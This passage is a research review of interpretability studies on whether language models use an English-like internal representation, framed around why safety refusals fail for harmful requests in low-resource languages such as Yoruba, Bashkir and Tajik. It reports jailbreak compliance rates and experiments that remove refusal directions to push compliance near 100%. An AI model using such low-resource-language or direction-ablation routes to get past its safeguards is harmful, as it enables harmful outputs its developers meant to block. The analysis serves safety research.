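The researchers used 166 words and phrases whose Japanese and Chinese versions differed in at least one character. When a word had several tokens, they multiplied the lens probabilities of the successive tokens.

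Zhong and colleagues then tested French and Chinese, which were not dominant languages in any of the models. Llama-2 still used English internally. In LLM-jp, English was more probable than Japanese when the output was French, and Japanese was more probable when the output was Chinese. They conclude that a model with two dominant languages uses the one more closely related to the output language. Swallow was an exception when translating between French and Chinese, as Japanese was more probable when the output was French than when it was Chinese. They suspect that Swallow's training data contained some French–Chinese word pairs, but they couldn't check.

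Vocabulary size may explain part of the difference between the models. Swallow has about 43,000 tokens and LLM-jp about 97,000, both more than Llama-2 has, so they probably have more whole Japanese words for the lens to detect.

Balanced training across many languages doesn't eliminate English from a model's intermediate layers. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the lens to 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya-23-8B translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20–27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output, but English was still the most probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, English dominated until the last layers, with little sign of other languages. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2, Chinese dominated most layers.

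That example is a poor test of a pivot, though, because the input was English and the output was Chinese. The English tokens could come from the prompt, and the Chinese ones could be the answer appearing early. The comparison across all 54 tasks is more useful, and it also showed significantly different language profiles in Aya-23 and the other two models.

The evidence that Qwen-3 partly uses Chinese is much weaker. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports Chinese tokens found by inspecting lens output for an English science question by eye. The method couldn't reliably distinguish Chinese from Japanese, because the two share many characters, so the paper doesn't count the Chinese tokens or place them specifically in the middle layers.

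The same work has stronger evidence that pretraining limits which languages a model can reason in. The researcher rewarded Qwen-3-8B for writing out its reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps, only six of 192 samples had any Japanese in their reasoning. A version of the model with further pretraining on Japanese reasoned in Japanese every time after a few hundred steps. These results concern the text the model writes, which may not match the form it uses internally.

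The lens and methods that group vectors by language also disagree before a model is fully trained. Bayazit and colleagues followed two models through pretraining and found that the two approaches seldom indicated the same dominant language at any stage.

### Training without English

Comparisons between finished models leave many differences uncontrolled. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20% and split the rest equally among the other four languages. All the models used a tokeniser built from equal amounts of each language, which removes one of the biases that complicate the lens results.

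The team then trained a *cross-layer transcoder* on each model. This is a second network that reproduces part of the model's computation using *features*, units that ideally each respond to one recognisable kind of text. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_l$ of its activations that came from each language $l$, and from those shares a multilingual score:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l$$

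A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to only two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. The team also trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and it showed the same rise and fall, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without English or any dominant language.

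The score doesn't measure whether a shared feature lies closer to one language than another. Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mainly on English may still align their shared space with English. Their result shows that English isn't needed to create the space, but it doesn't show how much English shapes it in a model like Llama-2.

The models were also very small, with about 178 million parameters, and the pattern did not appear in the four-layer models. In the 90% English mixture, each of the other languages still made up 2.5% of the data, far more than a language such as Yoruba does in a typical corpus.

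### English as a default output language

*Language Defaults Before Content* used patching to find when the content and the language of a model's output are each determined. The main model was the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B before instruction tuning. The experiments used whole sentences and included languages that the model translates badly, such as Kashmiri and Khmer.

They chose a sentence that Gemma translated well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, and badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. They also ran three controls, which can transfer an output language but not the content of the sentence: patching in a vector from a different sentence, patching in the average over all the good runs, and adding the average difference between good and bad runs to the original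 vector.

When the good run was in English, the patches had little effect before layer 15. The researchers scored how closely each output matched the correct English translation, from 0 to 100, based on shared characters and words. A vector from the same sentence raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, and a vector from a different sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. Depending on the language pair, 68–94% of the outputs were in English. At this point the vector therefore carried an instruction to write English and no information about the sentence.

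Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. When both runs had the same output language, patching that layer with a vector from the right sentence improved the translation by 1.79 points, and a vector from the wrong sentence worsened it by 2.35. In a four-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a vector from another question, it stayed near chance.

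Most other output languages took effect only around layers 22–24, and often the patch failed to switch the language at all. It turned 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese, but only 12% of Norwegian Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs into Russian. The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
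| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The steps are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10–13.

The logit lens gave similar timing to patching on the same prompts. When Gemma translated English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% up to layer 23, then reached 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Chinese characters also rose at layer 24 in translations into Chinese. For Nynorsk, the probability of Latin script rose from about 50% at layer 15 to 81% at layer 17. The two methods agreed less closely for English, because the probability of English function words peaked six layers after patching had begun to switch most outputs to English.

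The researchers conclude that the English in the middle layers is a default output language, which the model replaces once it settles on the language to write in. They also treat other well-resourced languages in Latin script as defaults, and these took effect early too. This may be why Italian appeared before the concept in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, although that experiment also used a different model and single words.

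This interpretation weakens the claim that models think in English. If the middle layers held the meaning of a sentence as English text, inserting a vector from an unrelated sentence should have carried over the wrong meaning. At layer 16, it made no measurable difference. The lens may show "flower" because a language-neutral concept of a flower combines with a general tendency to write English.

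The evidence for this interpretation has limits. In the patches that switched the output to English, the source prompt had explicitly asked for English, so the patches alone can't show whether the model defaulted to English or followed the instruction. The case for an English default also relies on the late switch to other languages and on the lens, which shows English words even when the prompt asks for Nynorsk. The patches changed only the last token, where the model prepares to write. A model could still process the prompt's words in an English-like form at earlier tokens, and the researchers warn that a failed patch doesn't mean the information is absent elsewhere. The interpretation also doesn't explain why Schut and colleagues found that English topic vectors steered models best, though those vectors may just have been less noisy.

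### Shared circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace which features influenced the answer. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and other features then selected the word in the right language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the circuits overlap but are not identical.

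Interventions supported this account. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing "small" with "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. They could also change the output language without changing the rest of the computation. However, these edits required unnaturally strong activations, and the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the English prompt.

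The researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

The shared features for "say large" nonetheless often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which relied more on additional features that select a word in a particular language. This resembles the default in Gemma, but the evidence comes from a different method and a commercial model that had been through safety training. A largely multilingual concept with an output stage that favours English fits the weak version of English-centred processing much better than the strong one.

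### What the jailbreak explanation needs

The explanation of the jailbreak would work just as well if the shared space were language-neutral. Safety training in English could tie refusal to language-neutral features that represent the harm, and a Zulu request might still activate those features too weakly to trigger a refusal. The first link in the explanation therefore requires only a shared concept space, which need not be English-like. Dumas and colleagues make part of this argument when they suggest that shared concepts would explain why safety training in English carries over to other languages.

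Whether the space is English or neutral would still affect which languages are vulnerable. In a neutral space, vulnerability should depend mainly on how well the model has learned to map a language into the space, and resemblance to English shouldn't matter in itself. In an English-centred space, a language close to English might be less vulnerable than an equally rare one that is very different. If a model's pivot were Chinese or Japanese, languages related to those might be less vulnerable instead. If the space is neutral, refusal directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai should also work about as well as English ones.

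The default output language is a weaker basis for the explanation. The English signal at layer 16 of Gemma contained no detectable content, so a prompt could produce it in full and still have a very low harm score. Strengthening that signal might only make the model reply in English. To restore refusals, an intervention would have to strengthen the part of the vector that represents the harmful content. However, a refusal is also an output, and safety training might have tied it partly to writing English. The layer-by-layer patching can't test this because it used models that hadn't been trained to refuse.

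A strongly shared space also makes the second link less plausible by default. The more features languages share, the less reason there is to expect that a harmful request in Zulu won't activate the ones that trigger refusal. But the best evidence for sharing comes from languages such as French, German and Chinese, and it doesn't show how far the sharing extends to languages with very little training text.

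## Whether low-resource prompts reach the shared representation

A shared concept space can explain the jailbreak only if prompts in low-resource languages reach it poorly. Researchers can test this on harmless tasks, such as reading comprehension and translating single words, where safety training should matter little. Their results depend heavily on the model, and a language that one model barely connects to English can be well connected in another.

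### Three ways to get a Yoruba question wrong

A model may answer a Yoruba question badly because it did not understand the question. It may also have understood the question, but in a region of its internal representations that it uses mainly for Yoruba and that is cut off from much of what it learned in English. Or it may have found the right answer in the shared representation and then failed to express it in Yoruba.

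The jailbreak explanation requires language-specific understanding, or at least partial understanding, because a model can't give a usable harmful answer without recovering the topic and what the user wants done. If the model failed only at the output, the features that trigger refusal would have received their usual input, and one would expect a garbled refusal rather than a harmful answer. Some of GPT-4's unclear replies in Hmong may have been garbled refusals.

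Models often understand low-resource prompts well enough to answer them. Aziz and colleagues found that models answered many harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones, so the models hadn't simply lost the ability to follow instructions. But understanding varies between models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, an audit of ten models that could call outside tools, 24.5% of Gemma-4-31B's replies to harmful Igbo requests were harmful when it called no tool. In two breakdowns of similar replies from the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, misunderstandings and deflections about the language outnumbered refusals by more than three to one.

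### Matching sentences with their translations

The broadest measurement of how well languages line up with English comes from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*. They took 100 sentences from a human-checked set of translations and ran each version through nine models. At every layer they averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens, giving later tokens more weight because those have taken in more of the sentence. They then checked whether each sentence was closer to its own English translation than to any other English sentence, and whether the same held in reverse:

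$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}(c_{ij},c_{ji})\right]$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between, say, Swahili sentence $i$ and English sentence $j$, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team did not use the cosines directly because in some languages even unrelated sentences have a high cosine with English. With 100 sentences, random vectors would almost never score 5% or more.

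Kargaran and colleagues published each language's score at its best layer, multiplied by the model's English score on a reading test. Dividing by that English score gives the approximate percentage of correct matches:

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 0.3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 77 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Thai | 4 | 38 | 95 | 98 |
| Swahili | 23 | 32 | 83 | 98 |
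| Urdu | 4 | 37 | 87 | 90 |
| Cebuano | 33 | 58 | 83 | 90 |
| Javanese | 33 | 35 | 79 | 82 |

The second link seems to hold for Llama 2, the model behind much of the evidence for an English-like concept space. It seems much weaker for Gemma 2, which matched Swahili almost as well as French. But many languages scored lower than those in the table. Over 116 languages, the average was 25% for Llama 2, 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and 72% for Gemma 2. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors at layer 13 of Llama 3.1, sentences from most of the 20 languages plotted had mixed together, but those from very low-resource languages remained in separate clusters.

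The scores also correlated with accuracy in each language, at 0.90 on average across models and tests. Mistral and Gemma 1 had nearly the same English reading score (84% and 85%), but Mistral matched fewer sentences and averaged 45% on the reading test in other languages, against Gemma's 56%. Poor alignment may not have caused the lower accuracy, since more training text in a language should improve both alignment and accuracy.

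A high matching score doesn't rule out the second link, because it shows only that the correct translation ranks first, not how strongly the model represents its meaning. Suppose English sentences about rain and football have the vectors (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and their Swahili translations have (1, 0, 6) and (0, 1, 6), where the third number reflects the language. The matching score is perfect because each Swahili sentence is closest to its English translation. But the meaning has only a quarter of its English strength, and the cosine between translations is only 0.16. If refusal requires that strength to pass a threshold, a harmful prompt could be matched to its English translation and still not trigger refusal. A low score is therefore stronger evidence for the second link than a high score is against it.

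### Language-specific regions in larger models

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, argue that larger models increasingly process a prompt in a region specific to its language. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion on multiple-choice questions. They used the logit lens at intermediate layers to compare the probability of the answer choices in the prompt's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers of smaller models, the English answers were more probable, but in Gemma-2-27B, answers in the prompt's language became more probable than the English ones from layer 22.

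In this comparison, the prompt contained the answer choices in its own language but not in English, so a larger model might favour the original versions merely because it is better at copying. When Llama-2 had to repeat a word, the probability of the non-English word also rose early.

However, the team found the same contrast without using the vocabulary. They ran 50 translated reading questions through two of the models and plotted the internal vectors in two dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, most languages lined up between layers 18 and 38. In Gemma-2-27B, they lined up only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and the vectors then clustered more tightly by language.

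Kargaran and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found better alignment in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 8B version. But most of the improvement was at the best layer, where the average score rose from 65% to 77%. Averaged over all layers, the score rose only from 40% to 41%. Both results would fit if a larger model aligns languages more accurately in some layers and keeps them separate in others, which may be the case. It would then matter which layers the refusal features read from.

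Lim and colleagues discuss Yoruba more than any other low-resource language. In Gemma-2-9B, its vectors were among the last to move towards those of other languages and never fully joined them. Little of what the models could answer in other languages carried over to Yoruba, even in larger models. This supports the second link, but the separation doesn't show that the model understood the questions, because a model that understood little Yoruba might also keep its vectors separate.

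Models generally did worse when their internal processing was further from English, though not in every case. On a test in ten languages, the more a Qwen model favoured the prompt's language over English, the less its answers agreed with those it gave in other languages. The correlation was –0.9 at all three model sizes. On the reading test, which covers 122 languages, including far more low-resource ones, the correlation was –0.4 for the smallest model and 0.0 for the largest. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. If so, a large model could give a competent answer from a language-specific region, as the jailbreak explanation requires.

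They also moved prompts closer to English. For each language, they averaged the difference between the vectors of 50 English questions and those of their translations, then added the result to the vector of the last token in new prompts. This raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. On the reading test, accuracy rose most in low-accuracy languages written in Latin script. The models answered with a letter from A to D, so the improvement can't have come from writing better English. The method resembles the fix that follows from the jailbreak explanation, but it helped less in larger models, which can give the most capable harmful answers. In Qwen-2.5-32B, it could make answers more consistent with those in English while making them less accurate.

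### Understanding a word and writing it

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tried to separate failures of understanding from failures at the output. They hypothesised that much of the poor text models produce in low-resource languages comes from failing to translate a correct internal answer into the intended language. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Neither model's developers list Telugu as a supported language.

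The team decoded the later layers with the logit lens. If any layer before the last produced a correct translation in any language other than the source, they counted the model as having understood the word. They then calculated the share of wrong final answers that came from the output stage:

$$\text{output share}=\frac{A_{\text{inside}}-A_{\text{final}}}{1-A_{\text{final}}}$$

$A_{\text{inside}}$ is the share of words the model got right at some intermediate layer, and $A_{\text{final}}$ is the share it got right in the end. If a model got 75% right internally and 35% right in the end, the output stage would account for 40 of the 65 failures per hundred words, or 62%. These are the averages over all target languages, in percent:

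| Source language | Aya: right at some intermediate layer | Aya: failures from output | Llama: failures from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Hindi | 76.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Telugu | 25.3 | 17.5 | 52.1 |

Aya mostly failed to understand the Telugu words. Llama understood the same words nearly as well as Hindi ones, although it officially supports far fewer languages than Aya. Flaws in the Telugu words therefore can't explain Aya's failure, and a language's general resource level is a poor guide to whether a particular model understands it.

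The output shares are probably too high. The team accepted a word only if it exactly matched one in their lists from Google Translate. These lists averaged 12.9 words per concept in Russian but only 1.4 in Yoruba and 1 in Amharic, so the team would have rejected many correct synonyms in low-resource languages. The test of understanding was also generous, because it accepted a match in any of some three dozen languages at any of several layers.

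The stages aren't fully separate either. When Aya translated from Spanish, it reached a correct answer at an intermediate layer 32.9 percentage points less often if the target was Amharic than if it was English. Asking for output in a low-resource language may also interfere with the earlier processing. Bafna and colleagues' setup differs from the usual jailbreak, in which both the prompt and the reply are in a low-resource language. They gave all their instructions in English and included only one source language that neither model supports.

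*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also understand a prompt without making full use of what they know. Llama-3.2-3B was right only 21.3% of the time when completing factual statements such as "The main religion in Thailand is" in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it into the prompt's language. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never became the top prediction.

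Lu and colleagues repaired some errors of both kinds by adding two vectors to the residual stream. To improve the conversion, they used the average difference between prompts that asked for a translation and prompts that asked for a fact. To improve recall, they used the average vector from prompts with five worked examples. Together, the vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Because the team used the same two vectors for every question and language, the vectors can't have supplied the individual answers. The model must already have extracted enough from each question to answer it, but the prompt hadn't engaged the relevant mechanism strongly enough.

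The experiment shows that a non-English prompt can engage a mechanism too weakly, which is a useful parallel to the proposed failure of refusal in jailbreaks. But it used one small model and no low-resource languages, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens to refusal in Yoruba or Tajik.

### Models that write out their reasoning in English

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually in English, which makes an English pivot directly visible. If a model writes an accurate English version of a Yoruba request, it has clearly understood the request, regardless of how its middle layers represent it.

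*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, using mathematical word problems and expert-level science questions in languages such as Swahili, Telugu, Gujarati and Malayalam. Reasoning in English was generally more accurate. On the word problems, its advantage was greater for lower-resource languages, and it was larger still on the science questions.

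They then had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of QwQ-32B's wrong answers came from mistranslating the question into English. On the word problems, the share was 77% of wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On the science questions, it ranged from 44% to 33%. Saji and colleagues describe these mistranslations as errors the model would have avoided by reasoning in the original language. But the model may have mistranslated some questions because it never understood them, in which case the choice of language would make little difference.

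*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) also attributes most of the gap between languages to failures in translating the question into the language of the reasoning. The researchers trained detectors to spot questions that a model had probably misunderstood and added an English translation only for those. With Qwen3-4B, translating about 20% of the questions worked nearly as well as translating all of them. So most questions didn't need translating, and the failures depended on the individual question as well as the language. Whether a jailbreak succeeds might likewise depend on both the request and the language, which would fit the finding that the requests that got past GPT-4 varied between languages.

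Models have a strong tendency to reason in English, but training can change it. *MET* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B reasoned in the language of the question less than 1% of the time. Forcing it to do so lowered its performance by 2.17 points on average, but training raised the rate to about 90% and slightly improved performance.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested whether agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) depend on English. They compared the sequences of tools that models chose for the same task across 41 languages. The models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in English, even for prompts in Devanagari, Tamil or Odia script. When told to reason in the task's language, Gemma-3-27B and Sarvam-M used a non-Latin script in less than 1% of the relevant runs.

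The researchers then removed the translation tool from four models. After correcting for the length of the tool sequences, they concluded that removal made the sequences less alike across languages in the three models that relied on the tool most. Without this correction, the sequences seemed to become more alike, but only because they were shorter and short sequences tend to look similar. Requiring the tool as the first step tended to help the models that had used it least. The researchers had predicted this for the last two models before running them.

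Mukherjee and colleagues describe the English pivot as causally important, but the evidence is mixed. Their experiment removed the translation tool and measured agreement between tool sequences, not refusals. They corrected for length in two ways, and both corrections showed an overall decline in agreement only for Gemma. For Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B, the two corrections gave opposite signs, so the conclusion rests on a count of individual benchmarks. The researchers recorded which tools the models named but never ran them. Without the translation tool, models turned to others, such as search and summarising, and they could still reason in English.

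There is even less evidence on safety. *Language Matters* (2025) guided QwQ-32B to reason in English or in the prompt's language and measured how often toxic prompts succeeded. The guidance worked here, with the model keeping to the prompt's language more than 97% of the time. Reasoning in English made attacks more successful in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish, and less successful only in Russian. If English reasoning reliably brought harmful prompts closer to the features that trigger refusal, it should have made attacks less successful. But none of these languages is low-resource, and QwQ-32B may already represent harm well in them.

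No published test seems to have checked whether English reasoning restores refusals in languages such as Yoruba or Tajik. Such a test would have to confirm that the model's English translation preserved the harmful request. A rise in refusals would then fit the English-centred explanation, but it would fit the sparse-training explanation equally well, because most refusals in the training data are in English. If refusals did not change despite an accurate translation, that would count against both explanations.

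## Whether languages share one refusal mechanism

The third link in the explanation is that the features that trigger refusal take their input from an English-like form. If so, a refusal direction found with English prompts should also control refusal in other languages. If every language had its own refusal mechanism, a direction from one language would have little effect on refusal in another. But an English direction should also transfer if the mechanism is language-neutral, so experiments that start from a language other than English are more informative.

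### PolyRefuse and the English direction

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse from the English prompts that Arditi's team had used to find the refusal direction. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two other safety test sets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Wang's team translated the prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. In each language, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, chose the best one on a small validation set, and tested it on 572 harmful prompts. They then translated the replies back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to label them as refusals or compliance.

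These are the compliance rates, in percent, for six of the 14 languages before any intervention:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Compliance with harmful requests is far higher in Yoruba than in any other language, but rates in the other languages don't closely follow resource levels. All three models complied more often in Japanese than in Thai, although Japanese has much more text online. The team also uses the term "safety-aligned" loosely. They flag compliance rates above 10%, yet treat German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned in Qwen, where all three exceed 10%.

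Removing the English direction raised compliance substantially across the models and languages tested. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of the requests, the rate rose to 87%. General damage to the model can't explain this. Removing the direction cut Llama's refusal rate in English from 99% to 2%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing either of two other candidate directions damaged the model more but left refusal rates at 100% and 55%.

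However, a compliant response isn't always harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma was asked for a campaign to shame overweight people and instead wrote one promoting a positive body image. Wang and colleagues count this as compliance but say such cases are a fairly small share of the total.

### Directions from other languages

The team then extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. In all three models, removing any one of these directions pushed compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Gemma's compliance also rose above 90% in Yoruba. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred well too.

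This result is consistent with refusal using a language-neutral space. It is strong evidence against separate mechanisms for German, Chinese and Thai, but weaker evidence against an English-like space. If a model converts German prompts into an English-like form, a direction extracted from them will resemble the English direction and work nearly as well. Small differences between directions are also hard to detect once the model complies with almost everything.

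The team also added directions from English, German and Thai. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages but stayed higher in Yoruba. In Gemma, adding the English direction roughly halved the Yoruba rate, to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language where "the concept of safety alignment does not exist". That seems too strong for Gemma, which already refused many Yoruba requests and refused about half of the rest after the intervention. The result suggests that a Yoruba prompt can engage the same refusal mechanism when the English direction is added. It doesn't show that the mechanism distinguishes harmful Yoruba prompts from harmless ones, because the team reports this effect only for harmful prompts.

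The models normally refused German, Chinese and Russian requests in the language of the prompt, so refusal doesn't generally depend on writing English. Llama's replies to Yoruba prompts do hint at a link, though. To score refusals, the team looked for the tokens that most often began a model's replies to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones. In Yoruba, these were Yoruba pronouns for Qwen and Gemma but "I" for Llama, so when Llama refused a Yoruba request, it apparently tended to do so in English.

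### Parallel directions and poorly separated clusters

Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English, which could explain why a shared mechanism would fail in Yoruba. In their plots, the harmful prompts that models answered lie between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that models refused.

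They support the first claim by comparing directions across layers. The cosine between the directions of different languages is highest around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15–19 in Qwen and layers 19–23 in Gemma. For the second claim, they use the *silhouette score*, which measures how clearly points fall into clusters. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance from the other prompts in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance from the prompts in the other cluster:

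$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for a language is the average over all its prompts. A value near 1 means compact clusters that lie far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. These are the scores for the five languages in the team's main comparison:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
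| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba comes second, ahead of German, even though Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Only Gemma, where Yoruba comes last, has scores that fit the explanation.

The team concedes that Yoruba is an anomaly and suggests that its harmful prompts form a compact cluster not far from the harmless one. This is plausible, because the silhouette score rewards compactness as well as distance. Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a harm score above 3. Two harmless German prompts score 0 and 2, and two harmful ones score 4 and 6. In Yoruba, the harmless prompts score 0 and 0.2, and the harmful ones 1 and 1.2. The silhouette score is 0.47 for German and 0.80 for Yoruba, but the model refuses both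 of the harmful German prompts and neither of the harmful Yoruba ones.

But this defence also undermines the silhouette score as evidence. The score measures distance in every direction, including directions unrelated to refusal, and does not show where the clusters lie relative to the threshold at which the model refuses. If the threshold explanation is right, the harm score is the relevant measure.

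Another experiment supports the team's account more directly. In six languages, not including Yoruba, they took the average vector of the harmful prompts that the models answered and subtracted the average vector of those they refused. Subtracting this difference from the vectors of answered prompts made the models refuse at least 75% of them, and all of them in several cases. Adding it to the vectors of refused prompts made the models answer between 20% and 100% of them. So the position of a harmful prompt's vector affects whether the model refuses it, at least in languages where the model usually refuses.

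### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only language in PolyRefuse with very little training text, so its failures might be specific to Yoruba. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. She translated the prompts with Google's paid service and checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages or share vocabulary with them. She is least confident about the Bashkir translations.

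She removed the direction from each language in turn and measured compliance in all four. The first row of the table gives the rates before any intervention, in percent:

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
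| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the Tajik direction gives a compliance rate of 92.0% in Tajik, which looks like a powerful effect until one notices that the rate was 92.0% to begin with. To correct for such ceilings, Ivanova divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

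A value of 1 means that the intervention eliminated all the remaining refusals, and 0 means that it had no effect. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts:

$$\Delta=\frac{0.722-0.879}{1-0.879}=-1.30$$

By this measure, the English direction has an effect of about 0.8 on Bashkir and 0.9 on Tajik. The Belarusian direction has an effect of 0.93 on English and 0.56 on Tajik, but only 0.13 on Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language.

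That conclusion fits Bashkir better than Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. Both increases are far larger than the reported uncertainty, and the corrected effects are about 0.30 and 0.63. The Tajik direction is a poor substitute for the English one, but it evidently contains something that affects refusal in other languages. Its lack of effect in Tajik is weak evidence because there were hardly any refusals to remove.

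Negative values also need careful interpretation. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir requests by 15.7 percentage points, the opposite of the expected effect. The correction divides this change by the 12.1 points by which compliance could have risen, giving −1.30, even though compliance could have fallen by 87.9 points. The direction may have captured something the model needs to write Bashkir. If removing it produced more confused replies, WildGuard might have counted some of them as refusals.

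Ivanova also added the English refusal direction. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She describes the last two effects as partial, though both cut compliance by more than half. The model therefore has a refusal mechanism that works on Bashkir and Tajik prompts, and the English direction can activate it.

The silhouette scores fit the compliance rates better here than in the earlier study. They are 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Compliance rises in the same order, except that Tajik has a slightly higher rate than Bashkir. It isn't clear why Yoruba separates so much worse in this model than in Qwen2.5-7B, where only English scored higher. The two studies used models of different sizes and measured the scores at different layers.

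### When a failed direction is only noise

The Bashkir direction may have failed because the extraction method needs examples of refusal, and a model that complies with 88% of harmful requests produces few. The failure therefore doesn't show that Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism.

Wang and colleagues give each harmful prompt a refusal score, which compares the probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal token to the probability that it begins with any other token. They discard prompts with negative scores before computing the refusal direction. This removes a few unrepresentative prompts in English, but in a language where the model rarely refuses, it may discard most of the data and leave an unusual set of prompts, such as those containing English loanwords.

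The last step, choosing among the candidate directions, is also less reliable if the model hardly refuses to begin with. Removing even the right direction then can't lower the refusal score much, so chance has more influence on which candidate is chosen.

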